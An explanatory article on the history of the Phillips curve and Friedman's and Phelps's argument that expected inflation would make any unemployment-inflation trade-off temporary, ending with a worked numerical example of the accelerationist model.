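# Friedman and Phelps's prediction that the Phillips curve would break down

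## Inflation, unemployment and the Phillips curve before 1967

For most of the 1960s, wage and price statistics suggested that a government could keep unemployment lower for as long as it liked by accepting a little steady inflation. In 1967 and 1968, two American economists working separately, Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps, argued from theory that this could not last, because people would come to expect the inflation, and the extra jobs would disappear while the inflation remained. Inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s, and the argument became a standard example of using theory to predict events before they happened. Mankiw and Reis (2017), in *Friedman's Presidential Address in the Evolution of Macroeconomic Thought*, describe Friedman's December 1967 lecture as a turning point in macroeconomic research.

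Friedman and Phelps attacked one interpretation of the Phillips curve, a relation in which lower unemployment goes with faster growth of wages or prices.

### Jobs, prices and spending

The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force without a job. The labour force consists of people who have jobs and people who are looking for them, so someone who has given up looking is not counted in it. In the United States, the modern figure comes from a monthly survey of households. Older figures are rougher. For example, the British figures for the years before 1914 come from trade union returns.

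Inflation is the yearly percentage rise in a price index, which tracks the cost of a representative basket of goods and services. If the basket cost 200 dollars last year and costs 206 dollars now, inflation is 3 per cent.

Nominal amounts are measured in money, and real amounts are corrected for changes in prices. If a worker's pay rises 5 per cent while prices rise 3 per cent, the nominal wage has risen 5 per cent and the real wage about 2 per cent. If prices also rise 5 per cent, the new wage buys the same amount as the old one. Employers care about the real wage too, because they compare the cost of an hour's work with the price of what it produces.

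Governments have two main ways of raising total spending. Through monetary policy, the central bank makes credit cheaper and more plentiful, so households and firms borrow and spend more. Through fiscal policy, the government spends more or cuts taxes so that people have more to spend. Either way, firms sell more and hire workers to increase production. The standard model of the time grew out of John Maynard Keynes's work on the Great Depression. As Mankiw and Reis explain, it showed how too little spending causes a slump and how the two policies could counter it, but it took the level of prices as given. An adviser could use the model to work out how much spending to add, but not how the added spending would affect inflation.

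### Phillips's British wages

In *The Relation between Unemployment and the Rate of Change of Money Wage* (1958), A. W. Phillips, a New Zealand economist at the London School of Economics, treated labour like any other commodity whose price rises when demand exceeds supply. He argued that when unemployment is low, employers compete for workers and wages rise quickly, but when it is high, workers resist pay cuts, so wages fall only slowly. He therefore expected the curve relating wage growth to unemployment to be steep at low unemployment and nearly flat at high unemployment. He also expected wages to rise faster in a year when unemployment was falling than in a year when average unemployment was the same but not falling.

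He plotted British wage growth against unemployment for each year from 1861 to 1913. To strip out the effect of rising and falling unemployment he sorted the years into six bands by unemployment rate and averaged each band. He then fitted a curve to the six averages, using least squares (the standard method of minimising squared errors) for the four bands up to 5 per cent and adjusting a constant by trial and error to suit the other two. With w for the yearly percentage change in money wages and U for the unemployment rate in per cent, the result was

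w = 9.638 / U^1.394 − 0.900

Phillips's formula gives wage growth of about 2.8 per cent a year at 2 per cent unemployment and 8.7 per cent at 1 per cent unemployment. Raising unemployment from 5.5 to 10 per cent lowers wage growth by only half a percentage point.

Two estimates from the curve mattered for policy: wages would be stable at about 5½ per cent unemployment, and prices at a little under 2½ per cent unemployment. The estimate for prices assumed that output per worker was growing by 2 per cent a year, so wages could rise at that pace without raising labour costs per unit of output.

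The more impressive part of the study is that a curve Phillips fitted only to data from before the First World War also closely matched wage changes in later periods. From 1925 to 1929, unemployment averaged 10.94 per cent and wages fell by 0.60 per cent a year, while the curve gives a fall of 0.56 per cent. From 1953 to 1957, after two world wars and the growth of mass trade unionism, wages rose by 3.0, 4.4, 6.9, 7.9 and 5.4 per cent in successive years, against 3.0, 4.5, 6.8, 8.0 and 5.2 per cent on the curve.

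Phillips's method accounts for some of the close fit. The fit for the 1950s depends on comparing each year's wage change with unemployment seven months earlier, a lag he introduced after seeing that the unlagged points formed a loop around the curve. Several years were far from the curve. Wages fell by 22.2 per cent in 1921 and 19.1 per cent in 1922, and in 1951 they rose by 10.5 per cent, compared with the 5.2 per cent given by the curve. Phillips attributed these exceptions to changes in the cost of living.

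Phillips supposed that competition among employers was already raising wages by 3 per cent a year, that import prices were rising at the same rate, and that productivity was growing by 2 per cent. Prices would then rise by about 1 per cent a year. A union that won a cost-of-living clause would gain nothing, because the clause would only relabel part of a rise that employers would have given anyway. If imports were a fifth of national income, import prices would have to rise by more than 13 per cent a year before the cost of living added to wage growth. This had almost never happened except around wars and devaluations, so Phillips treated price rises as an occasional disturbance. His equation has no term for the inflation that workers and employers expect. He ended by calling his conclusions "of course tentative" and asking for much more detailed research.

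### Lipsey's explanation

In 1960 Richard Lipsey, who had commented on Phillips's draft, proposed a theory to explain the curve. As Vansteenberghe (2026) describes it in *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule*, wages in any single labour market rise faster the greater the excess demand for labour, that is, the more the jobs on offer exceed the workers available. Excess demand cannot be observed directly, so the theory uses unemployment as a proxy.

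The Phillips curve bends because it uses unemployment as a stand-in for excess demand for labour. Even when the supply of labour matches demand, some people are between jobs, so unemployment is above zero. Unemployment falls as excess demand grows, but it can't fall below zero. Each further increase in excess demand therefore reduces unemployment by less, while adding as much as before to wage growth.

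Lipsey also showed that, because the curve bends, uneven unemployment across separate markets raises average wage growth. By Phillips's equation, wages grow by 2.8 per cent if every region has 2 per cent unemployment. If half the regions have 1 per cent and the other half 3 per cent, average unemployment is still 2 per cent, but average wage growth is about 5 per cent. The national curve therefore sits above the curve for a single market and moves when the spread of unemployment changes. Lipsey used this to explain why the yearly points looped around the line over each trade cycle.

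On this theory the curve measures how fast wages adjust while a market is out of balance, not a set of equilibria among which a government may choose. Schwarzer, in a doctoral thesis on the curve's history, finds that both Phillips and Lipsey understood it this way in 1960, but that a few years later Lipsey drew a stable curve and used it to pick the best combination of unemployment and inflation. Lipsey's wage equation also included a term for the cost of living, but this term measured price changes that had already happened rather than those people expected.

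### An American menu

According to Gordon's *The History of the Phillips Curve*, before Phillips most economists in the United States assumed that inflation stays near zero until the economy reaches full employment and takes off only beyond it. They were puzzled when prices crept upward from 1955 to 1958 despite idle factories and slack labour markets. Some blamed too much spending ("demand-pull"), while others blamed unions and large firms that raised wages and prices regardless of demand ("cost-push"). The Phillips curve offered a possible explanation, because it showed inflation rising smoothly as unemployment falls, with no threshold at full employment.

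Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow, both of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took up the Phillips curve in a talk to the American Economic Association in December 1959. In the printed version, *Analytical Aspects of Anti-Inflation Policy* (1960), they plotted the yearly growth of American manufacturing pay against unemployment and admitted that there were "points all over the place". They set aside the years from 1933 to 1941, when pay rose despite mass unemployment, and the early years of the First World War. The remaining years showed a pattern, but it had shifted over time. Early in the century, pay had grown by 2 to 3 per cent a year when about 3 per cent of the labour force was out of work. After 1946, the same growth in pay went with unemployment of 5 or 6 per cent. The American curve had therefore shifted once within living memory, while the British curve had apparently been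 stable for almost a century.

To get from wages to prices, they subtracted productivity growth, which they put at 2½ per cent a year. A 2½ per cent pay rise would therefore leave unit labour costs and prices unchanged, while a 7 per cent rise would raise prices by 4½ per cent. They marked two points on the resulting curve: stable prices with about 5½ per cent unemployment, and 3 per cent unemployment with inflation of 4 to 5 per cent a year. In the caption, they called the curve a "menu of choice between different degrees of unemployment and price stability".

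Samuelson and Solow had little evidence for their menu. Hoover (2014), in *The Genesis of Samuelson and Solow's Price-Inflation Phillips Curve*, reconstructs how they made it and confirms that they ran no regression and never plotted prices against unemployment. They described a wage curve in words, converted it to prices and drew a line. Hoover finds that the line matches a curve of Phillips's form through their two marked points and a third implied by their text, at which unemployment is 8 per cent and prices fall by 2½ per cent a year. He also finds their figures reasonable by the rough standard they set themselves. In the four post-war years when unemployment was near 3 per cent, pay had grown by about 8 per cent, a little more than they had assumed.

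Samuelson and Solow called their estimates of the trade-off between inflation and unemployment their best guesses for the next few years, and warned that it would be wrong to expect the trade-off to stay the same for longer. Policy itself might shift the curve. A period of high unemployment could lower people's expectations of wage growth and shift the curve down, so that after a decade the country could have stable prices with more people in work. Or the long-term unemployed could become harder to employ, which would shift the curve up. Samuelson and Solow did not say which outcome they expected.

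Gordon faults Samuelson and Solow for working through only the case of high unemployment and never asking what a long boom would do to expectations. That criticism is fair to their passage on the menu of inflation and unemployment, but slightly unfair to the paper as a whole. Several pages earlier, they had written that a period of high demand and rising prices shapes attitudes and expectations in ways that favour further inflation. They left open whether inflation must therefore accelerate, writing that "it may be that creeping inflation leads only to creeping inflation". Historians still argue over how many economists thought the menu was permanent.

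### The record of the 1960s

The Employment Act of 1946 committed the federal government to "maximum employment" but did not define it numerically. In 1962 President Kennedy's Council of Economic Advisers set a target of 4 per cent unemployment. According to Herren, in *The Council of Economic Advisers' View of the Full-Employment Unemployment Rate*, it chose that target within a Phillips curve analysis. Unemployment was 5.6 per cent that February (Time, 1962). The Council's goals in the *Economic Report of the President* (1962) also included "Full and Sustained Prosperity Without Inflation". On Samuelson and Solow's 1960 curve, 4 per cent unemployment would bring inflation of a little over 2 per cent, so the two goals were not fully compatible.

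Walter Heller chaired the Council, with Solow and the Yale economist James Tobin in supporting roles. According to Gordon, they believed the Eisenhower administration had settled for too much unemployment and too little inflation, and they persuaded Kennedy to propose large income tax cuts. The Johnson administration carried out the cuts in 1964 and 1965, and spending on the Vietnam War then added to demand.

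The table gives the annual unemployment rate and the rise in consumer prices, both from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The last column shows the inflation that the 1960 menu implies for each year's unemployment rate, calculated from a curve through the three points in Hoover's reconstruction.

| Year | Unemployment (%) | Inflation (%) | Inflation on the 1960 menu (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 6.7 | 1.0 | −1.3 |
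| 1962 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 1963 | 5.7 | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| 1964 | 5.2 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 1965 | 4.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 1966 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 1967 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| 1968 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| 1969 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 3.3 |

When Friedman spoke in December 1967, people had understandable reasons to trust the relation. Unemployment had fallen almost without interruption while inflation rose, and the plotted points followed the curve that Phillips and Lipsey had described. From 1965 to 1967, inflation came within half a percentage point of guesses that two economists had made at the end of 1959 without running a regression. The trade-off also looked favorable, since unemployment fell by nearly three percentage points between 1961 and 1967 while inflation rose by about two.

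The last two rows fit a stable curve less well. Between 1966 and 1969 unemployment changed by only 0.3 of a point while inflation nearly doubled, and by 1969 inflation was more than two points above the menu. A believer in a stable curve could argue that the economy had reached the steep stretch, where a small fall in unemployment brings a large rise in inflation, and that Samuelson and Solow had drawn that stretch too flat. The whole curve may also have begun to move upward. Nine annual points, with unemployment hardly changing over the last four, were not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

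## Friedman's argument in his 1967 address

Friedman offered a reason why the whole curve should move. A monetary economist at the University of Chicago, he gave his presidential address to the American Economic Association in Washington on 29 December 1967. In the printed version, *The Role of Monetary Policy* (Friedman, 1968), he said that a central bank cannot hold either interest rates or unemployment at a chosen level "for more than very limited periods". He dealt with interest rates first, because experience had already persuaded many of his listeners on that point, and then applied the same reasoning to unemployment.

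### Holding interest rates down

Suppose the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, buys government bonds to lower interest rates. The purchases push up bond prices, which lowers the yield for new buyers. They also add to banks' reserves, so banks lend more. Interest rates fall. Up to this point, Friedman agreed with both the bankers and the academic economists.

He then traced the effects of the extra money. Households and firms spend more, which raises other people's incomes. People with higher incomes want to hold more money and borrow more, and if prices also rise, the existing stock of money buys less. All three changes push interest rates back up. Friedman thought they would start to reverse the initial fall within a year and return rates to their old path after a year or two.

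A fourth effect takes interest rates above that path. Irving Fisher, an American economist of the early twentieth century, had applied the distinction between nominal and real to interest rates. Approximately,

nominal interest rate = real interest rate + expected inflation

A lender who earns 4 per cent interest while prices are stable gains 4 per cent in purchasing power. If lender and borrower both expect prices to rise by 3 per cent a year, the lender will ask for about 7 per cent, and the borrower will agree because the dollars he repays will be worth less. A central bank that keeps creating money fast enough to cause lasting inflation therefore ends up with higher interest rates than it started with. Friedman cited Brazil, Chile and the United States of the 1960s, where money growth and interest rates were both high, and contrasted them with Switzerland and with the United States from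 1929 to 1933, where both were low.

Friedman then restated the argument using an idea from the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, who had distinguished the market rate of interest from a "natural" rate. Real forces, such as thrift and the return on investment, determine the natural rate, and a central bank can hold the market rate below it only by causing inflation. Friedman added Fisher's distinction between real and nominal rates. If the natural rate is 4 per cent and nobody expects inflation, a market rate of 3 per cent is one point too low and causes inflation. Once people expect 2 per cent inflation, the nominal natural rate is 6 per cent, and a market rate of 3 per cent is three points too low. To keep the market rate at 3 per cent, the central bank has to create money even faster, and people come to expect the resulting inflation as well.

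Friedman could point to actual failures to keep interest rates low. The Federal Reserve had supported the price of government bonds during and after the Second World War. It gave up the commitment in a 1951 agreement with the Treasury and formally ended the policy in 1953. Other central banks had also tried to keep rates low and had to stop. But the American policy lasted about six years after the war, so Friedman's "very limited periods" could be fairly long.

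### The natural rate of unemployment

Friedman used a counterpart to Wicksell's natural rate of interest to explain why the Federal Reserve could not pick an unemployment rate, say 3 per cent, and loosen or tighten policy until it got there. At any moment, he argued, there is some level of unemployment at which real wages rise at their normal long-run pace, which depends on investment and technical progress. When unemployment is below that level, employers want more workers than they can find, which puts upward pressure on real wages, while higher unemployment puts downward pressure on them.

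Friedman called this level the natural rate of unemployment and defined it as the level "ground out by the Walrasian system of general equilibrium equations". Léon Walras, a nineteenth-century French economist, had described an economy as a set of simultaneous equations in which prices balance supply and demand in every market. Friedman's definition required the equations to include the actual characteristics of the markets for labour and goods, including market imperfections, random changes in demand and supply, the cost of finding out about vacancies and available workers, and the cost of moving. With these included, some unemployment remains even when total spending is adequate, because a worker who loses a job in one town needs time to find another elsewhere.

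Nobody had written down such a system for a real economy, and Friedman did not try. Leeson (2000), in *The Rise of the Natural-Rate of Unemployment Model*, remarks that Friedman was ordinarily sceptical about the practical value of Walrasian economics. The definition gives no way to calculate the natural rate, and Friedman conceded that economists had "no method to estimate accurately and readily the natural rate".

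He used the word "natural", as Wicksell had, to separate real causes from monetary ones, and he insisted that the natural rate could change. In the United States, he said, minimum wages, federal laws on pay under government contracts, and strong trade unions all raised it. Better employment exchanges and better information about vacancies would lower it. This qualification is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. If unemployment stays low for years without inflation accelerating, a defender can say that the natural rate has fallen, which is hard to disprove without an independent measure of the rate.

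### What Phillips left out

Friedman called Phillips's article an important and original contribution with "a basic defect": it failed to distinguish nominal wages from real wages. Since employers and workers both care about real wages, a shortage of workers should raise the real wage that people expect, whereas Phillips had related unemployment to the growth of money wages. The two versions are equivalent only if everyone expects stable prices and goes on expecting them whatever happens. Friedman gave his correction in words. In symbols it is

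growth of money wages − expected inflation = f(U)

where U is the unemployment rate and f is a downward-sloping curve like Phillips's. If people expect one more point of inflation, money wages grow one point faster at every unemployment rate. A chart of money wages against unemployment then has a separate Phillips curve for each rate of expected inflation.

Friedman's example was Brazil, where a few years earlier people had expected prices to rise by more than 75 per cent a year. Wages had to rise by that much to keep their purchasing power. The government then brought inflation down to about 45 per cent, and unemployment rose sharply. Wage growth also slowed, but wages now outpaced prices because people still expected the old inflation. If wages were rising by 60 per cent a year, for instance, the real cost of labour was rising by about 10 per cent a year.

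Brazil shows why a single curve cannot cover every country. On Phillips's British equation, wage growth of 45 per cent would require unemployment of about a third of 1 per cent, yet Brazilian wages were rising faster than that while people were losing their jobs. The example is weak evidence for the rest of Friedman's argument. He gave no unemployment figures and cited no study, and the episode involved a government reducing inflation, while his main claim was about a government trying to reduce unemployment.

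In a footnote to this example (footnote 5), Friedman explained when a Phillips curve would look stable. If average inflation has been steady for a long time, expected inflation has been too, and the data points should lie along a well-defined curve. Curves for different countries or periods should be higher where average inflation has been higher. If inflation has varied a great deal, there should be no clear curve. Friedman claimed only an "impression" that these patterns matched what researchers had found.

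This footnote is the most testable part of the address, because it does not require measuring the natural rate. It also explains evidence that seemed to favour a permanent trade-off. Phillips had fitted his curve to years when Britain was on the gold standard and had no sustained inflation, and Friedman's theory predicts a good fit under those conditions. The fit therefore could not show what would happen if a government held inflation at 5 per cent.

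Friedman added that researchers had found it helpful to include the rate of price change in their wage equations. Forder (2018), in *What was the message of Friedman's Presidential Address*, takes this as a sign that Friedman knew most statistical work since Phillips had already dealt with the defect. That work had dealt with it only partly. Adding price changes to an equation lets inflation affect wages, but Friedman's version requires expected inflation to raise wages one for one. If the effect is only half as large, a permanent trade-off remains, though it is steeper than Phillips's curve suggests.

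### The 3 per cent target

Friedman then described what happens if a central bank tries to hold unemployment at 3 per cent when the natural rate is higher. In his example, prices have been stable and unemployment starts above 3 per cent.

The central bank makes the money supply grow faster. People hold more cash than they want, interest rates fall for a while, and spending rises. Firms and workers have set prices and wages expecting prices to stay stable, so at first most of the extra spending raises output, with employees working longer hours and unemployed people taking jobs.

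Selling prices then begin to rise faster than wages. If prices rise by 3 per cent and wages by 2 per cent, the real cost of an hour's work to employers falls by about 1 per cent, so they want to hire more workers. Workers still judge their pay by the old prices, so they believe their real wage has risen by 2 per cent, and more of them want to work. Employment increases because employers see that the real wage has fallen while workers mistakenly believe it has risen.

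The workers' mistake does not last. They notice that prices have risen, begin to expect further rises, and ask for higher money wages, which employers pay because they are short of staff. As real wages climb back towards their original level, employers lose their reason for the extra hiring. Unemployment returns to where it was, even though the central bank is still creating money at the faster rate. Prices are now rising steadily, as everyone expects.

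The central bank can get back to 3 per cent unemployment only by surprising people again, which means making money grow faster than before. Friedman's conclusion, the accelerationist prediction, was that unemployment can stay below the natural rate "only by accelerating inflation". He summarized it as "A rising rate of inflation may reduce unemployment, a high rate will not." He also argued that a central bank that aimed for unemployment above the natural rate would produce accelerating deflation.

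In this account, inflation affects unemployment, whereas Phillips and Lipsey had treated low unemployment as the cause of faster wage growth. Uneasy Money's *Milton Friedman and the Phillips Curve* (2018) notes that the direction of cause in the short-run curve is ambiguous. Friedman's example includes both directions, since surprise inflation creates jobs and the resulting shortage of labour then pushes wages up. The direction matters for policy because, if the jobs come from surprise, a government can't keep them by announcing and delivering steady 4 per cent inflation.

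Friedman drew a more general rule from the two cases. A central bank controls nominal quantities, beginning with the money it issues. It can use that control to fix another nominal quantity, such as the exchange rate, the price level or the inflation rate, but not a real quantity, such as the real interest rate, the unemployment rate or the growth of real national income.

### How long the gains last

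The practical importance of this argument depends on how long people take to adjust to unexpected inflation. Friedman said there was systematic evidence on timing for interest rates but none for unemployment. His "personal judgment" was that the initial effects of higher, unexpected inflation would last two to five years and then begin to reverse, and that full adjustment would take "a couple of decades". These estimates applied to changes in inflation of the size the United States had experienced. In South America, where the changes were much larger, people adjusted far more quickly.

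Nelson (2018), in *Seven Fallacies Concerning Milton Friedman's "The Role of Monetary Policy"*, lists as a fallacy some readers' view that Friedman thought a central bank could keep unemployment low for twenty years. In passages quoted by the economics blog Conversable Economist, Nelson argues that most of the gain in jobs comes in the first two to five years, and that the decades refer to smaller after-effects. Friedman's wording supports this reading, since he says that the initial effect begins to reverse after those first years. Even so, five years is longer than an American presidential term, so a politician could accept the whole argument and still find the tradeoff attractive.

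Mankiw and Reis note that such slow adjustment fits adaptive expectations, in which people revise their forecast each period by a fraction of their last error. If people correct half their error each year and inflation jumps from zero to 4 per cent and stays there, they underestimate it by 4 points in the first year, 2 in the second, 1 in the third and half a point in the fourth. The stimulus fades as the error shrinks. If inflation keeps rising, however, their forecasts never catch up, and unemployment can stay below the natural rate for as long as the central bank tolerates the rise.

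In his first draft, from July 1967, Friedman had gone further. Forder, who compared the drafts in the archive at the Hoover Institution, reports that Friedman expected each new round of stimulus to fool people for less time than the last. Eventually they would anticipate the acceleration itself, and the outcome would be "ultimately explosive inflation". Friedman also roughly estimated that rapid money growth in the United States, which began in about 1961, had mainly affected output for about four years, and that prices had begun to accelerate noticeably only in 1965. He concluded that the time scale of the explosion might be "measured in quinquennia, not years or months". He cut both passages before giving the address.

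### An inconsistency about wages

Forder (2016), in *A Neglected Inconsistency in Milton Friedman's AEA Presidential Address*, found an elementary error in the 3 per cent example. Friedman says that in the first stage unemployed people take jobs "at former nominal wages", so money wages have not changed. A few lines later he says that the real wage workers expect has gone up. These statements contradict each other, because if wages are unchanged and workers expect stable prices, they expect the same real wage as before. The summary above avoids the problem by letting wages rise by 2 per cent.

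The table compares the two versions when prices have risen by 3 per cent and workers have not yet noticed.

| | Wages unchanged, as Friedman wrote | Wages up 2 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Real wage as employers see it | down about 3 per cent | down about 1 per cent |
| Real wage as workers see it | no change | up 2 per cent |

Forder agrees that the argument can be repaired. Replacing "former" with "higher" would be enough. Friedman described the process correctly in 1972 and 1987, with money wages rising at the start. The wording was probably not a late typing mistake, because the July draft already has "former wages". According to Forder, only the economist David Laidler had noticed the problem before him, in the early 1990s.

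The conclusion holds even if the sentence is left as Friedman wrote it. If wages stay the same while prices rise by 3 per cent, labour becomes 3 per cent cheaper for employers, so they offer more jobs. Some unemployed people who were already looking for work at the going wage accept them, without believing that pay has risen. When workers later discover that their pay buys 3 per cent less, they ask for 3 per cent more. Once they get it, employers face the original real wage again and have no reason to keep the extra staff. The extra jobs therefore disappear, although the explanation of why people took them is different. This holds only if workers eventually bargain over real wages and the extra employment requires a real wage lower than they will knowingly accept.

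Forder raises a more serious difficulty about the starting point. He argues that, on the standard view in the 1960s, an economy with unemployed workers and idle factories could expand without extra inflation until it reached full employment. On this view, unions and other cost pressures determined inflation, largely independently of unemployment. If that view is right, extra spending can create jobs without raising inflation, so people have no reason to expect more inflation, and nothing in Friedman's example would reverse the gain in jobs.

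Friedman's example does not answer this objection, because it assumes that there is one natural rate and that the target is below it. Anyone who rejected the first assumption, or who thought that 3 or 4 per cent unemployment was still above the natural rate, had no reason to accept his conclusion for the United States. American figures gave Friedman some support, since inflation had nearly doubled between 1965 and 1967 as unemployment fell.

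### What Friedman predicted

Friedman predicted in the address that if a central bank used faster money growth to hold unemployment below the natural rate, inflation would have to keep rising. If the bank instead settled for a higher but steady rate of inflation, unemployment would return to the natural rate. He gave no date for either outcome and no figure for inflation or unemployment. He also did not mention oil or any other supply shock, which is a sudden change in costs that pushes prices up and output down.

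He did not say that the condition applied to the United States either. His July draft used a target of 4 per cent unemployment, the official target since 1962, but by September he had changed it to 3 per cent. Forder reads this as a deliberate step away from criticising actual policy. Unemployment was 3.8 per cent in 1967, and a listener could not have told from the address whether Friedman thought that was too low. His most direct comment on current events was that the Federal Reserve had been expanding the money supply "at a more rapid pace than can long be maintained without appreciable inflation". Inflation did rise over the next two years, but the warning was so vague that it could hardly have proved wrong.

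The address also contains only a mild form of stagflation, the combination of high inflation with high unemployment or weak growth. In the 3 per cent example, unemployment rises only to its former level while inflation stays high. Unemployment goes above that level only in the example of Brazil, where the government was bringing inflation down.

Forder goes further and argues that the address was never mainly about the Phillips curve. Friedman closed by recommending that the central bank make the money supply grow at a steady, announced rate instead of adjusting policy to events. He suggested 3 to 5 per cent a year on a broad measure. Forder also finds that Friedman did not present the address as an important statement about the Phillips curve until 1975. When he lectured on the subject in November 1971, with the breakdown of the American curve already visible, he did not claim to have forecast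 it. This is good evidence about what Friedman wanted to emphasise in 1967, and a reason to distrust later accounts of a bold prophecy. The conditional prediction is nevertheless in the printed text.

Friedman made dated forecasts elsewhere. Leeson dates Friedman's first written account of the full model to April 1966, and writers sometimes cite a comment he published that year in a volume on the guideposts, the government's voluntary limits on wage and price increases. The core idea is older. Forder quotes a 1958 paper for a congressional committee in which Friedman argued that keeping the benefits of rising prices would require ever faster increases.

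The 1966 forecast closest to later events was Friedman's "Inflationary Recession", published in *Newsweek* on 17 October. *News-Magazine Monetarism* (Nelson, 2002) quotes his explanation that rising prices had stimulated the economy "because they were rising faster than people had anticipated", and that only still faster inflation could prolong such an expansion. The Federal Reserve had instead cut money growth sharply since April, so Friedman predicted, "There will be an inflationary recession" (quoted in Leeson).

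His forecast was partly right. Growth slowed in the first quarter of 1967, and Time reported that Friedman blamed the Federal Reserve's overreaction. Inflation continued, but average unemployment was no higher in 1967 than in 1966, and Friedman later called the episode a "mini-recession". The forecast relied heavily on the cut in money growth, so it was a weak test of his claim about expectations.

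His later forecasts were more specific. In 1969, when most economists outside the government expected the country to avoid a recession, he warned in Time's *The Rising Risk of Recession* that one was coming, and it began within a year. Nelson's (2024) slides for a talk on Friedman's record list several forecasts from 1977. That October, Friedman told a financial firm that inflation in 1978 would be between 7 and 10 per cent, against a consensus forecast of 6 per cent, and wrote in *Newsweek* that it would reach double digits in 1979 or 1980. Consumer prices rose by 7.6 per cent in 1978 and 11.3 per cent in 1979.

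Leeson recounts that in 1974 Friedman was equally definite, but wrong, in predicting that the world oil price could not stay at 10 dollars a barrel and would fall dramatically within six to nine months. His successful inflation forecasts also provide little evidence about the natural rate. Nelson found in a study of the *Newsweek* columns that Friedman based these forecasts mainly on how fast the money supply had been growing, and that he avoided estimating how far the economy was from full employment.

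## Phelps's model and a worked example

Friedman made his argument in words, but Edmund Phelps had already put a similar one into equations in the first half of 1966, during a sabbatical from Yale that took him to the London School of Economics, where Phillips taught. He circulated a long version that August as *Optimal Employment and Inflation over Time* (1966). A shorter version, Phelps's (1967) *Phillips Curves, Expectations of Inflation and Optimal Unemployment over Time*, came out in August 1967, four months before Friedman's address, in *Economica*, the journal that had published Phillips's and Lipsey's articles.

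Phelps began by asking how much total spending a government should aim for if this year's choice changes the choices available later. He thought other economists had left time out by picking the best point on a fixed Phillips curve.

Phelps reasoned that once people expect the inflation that goes with the chosen point, the curve moves up and that point is no longer available. In Friedman's example, the central bank keeps to its unemployment target regardless, but Phelps thought a government would more probably accept some extra unemployment and some extra inflation after each shift. Unemployment would end up back at its equilibrium rate, with inflation far above the rate the government had originally chosen. On this path unemployment and inflation rise together, which is closer to the 1970s than anything in Friedman's address, though Phelps gave no dates or magnitudes either.

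### The equations of 1967

Phelps measured activity by a "utilization ratio", y, which in his model moves in step with the share of the population in work. High y therefore means low unemployment. His price equation is

ṗ/p = f(y) − x

Here p is the price level and ṗ is its rate of change over time, so ṗ/p is inflation. The symbol x stands for the rate at which people expect prices to fall, so −x is expected inflation. Phelps apologised for this notation, which he chose to show the similarity to an older problem about saving. The function f rises more and more steeply with y and equals zero at one level of employment, y*.

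If people expect stable prices, inflation is zero at y* and positive above it. Expected inflation raises the whole curve, as in Friedman's account, and actual inflation equals expected inflation only at y*. Phelps called the unemployment rate at y* the equilibrium rate, which is the same as Friedman's natural rate.

A second equation describes how expectations change:

rate of change of expected inflation = a(ṗ/p + x)

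The expression in brackets is the forecasting error, actual inflation minus expected inflation. The function a is zero when the error is zero and increases as the error increases. This is a general form of adaptive expectations. Phelps took the idea from Phillip Cagan's 1956 study of hyperinflation, published in a book edited by Friedman.

By the first equation, the forecasting error is simply f(y), whatever people expect. Putting that into the second equation gives

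rate of change of expected inflation = a(f(y))

Expected inflation no longer appears on the right-hand side, so how fast it rises depends only on employment. If two countries, one with 10 per cent inflation and one with none, held employment equally far above y*, inflation would rise at the same pace in both and would keep rising for as long as employment stayed there.

Phelps's prediction depends on the assumption that expected inflation raises actual inflation one for one. He thought there could be "no real question" about this, provided the supply of labour did not depend on interest rates. Without the assumption, two economies that differed only in their fully expected rate of inflation would have different levels of output, employment and real wages. He was less confident about f, the part he had taken from Phillips, and conceded that the simple Phillips curve did not adequately describe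 how wages behave.

Much like Friedman, Phelps argued that the curve had looked stable in earlier studies because expected inflation had varied little. Some researchers had found that past inflation had only a weak effect on wages. Phelps suggested that this was because past inflation was a very poor substitute for expected inflation, which belonged in the equation. Both explanations are plausible, but they meant that the available data could hardly count against his model.

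### The modern form and the vertical curve

Textbooks now use unemployment instead of y and replace both of Phelps's functions with straight lines:

π = πᵉ − b(u − u*)

Δπᵉ = λ(π − πᵉ)

- π is inflation this year, and πᵉ is the inflation people expected for this year.
- u is the unemployment rate, and u* is its equilibrium or natural rate.
- b is the number of points of inflation added by each point of unemployment below u*.
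- Δπᵉ is the change in expected inflation from this year to next.
- λ is the fraction of this year's forecasting error that people correct, between zero and one.

Applying the second equation year after year makes expected inflation a weighted average of past inflation. With λ at 0.5, the weights are one half for the latest year, one quarter for the year before, one eighth for the year before that, and so on.

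To find the long-run curve, suppose inflation has been steady for so long that people expect exactly the rate they get. Then π = πᵉ, and the first equation becomes

0 = −b(u − u*), so u = u*

Inflation has cancelled out, so unemployment would be u* whether inflation were zero, 5 or 50 per cent. On a chart with unemployment along the bottom and inflation up the side, the possible long-run positions form a vertical line, which means there is no long-run trade-off between the two.

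This result does not require adaptive expectations. Any way of forming expectations will do, as long as people eventually come to expect a steady rate of inflation correctly. The accelerationist prediction requires more. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

Δπᵉ = −λb(u − u*)

If a government holds unemployment one point below u*, expected inflation rises by λb points every year, and actual inflation rises with it.

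### A five-year boom

This example uses round numbers rather than estimates: u* = 5, b = 0.5 and λ = 0.5. Everyone initially expects stable prices. On the original Phillips curve, the government can then choose 3 per cent unemployment with 1 per cent inflation, 5 per cent unemployment with stable prices, or 7 per cent unemployment with prices falling by 1 per cent a year. It chooses 3 per cent unemployment and holds it there for five years.

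| Year | Unemployment (%) | Expected inflation (%) | Actual inflation (%) | Inflation on the original curve (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1 |
| 6, returning to 5% | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 6, going to 7% | 7 | 2.5 | 1.5 | −1 |

In the first year, inflation and unemployment match the Phillips curve exactly. In the second year, people expect half a point of inflation, so the same unemployment rate brings inflation of 1.5 per cent. By the fifth year, inflation is 3 per cent and still rising.

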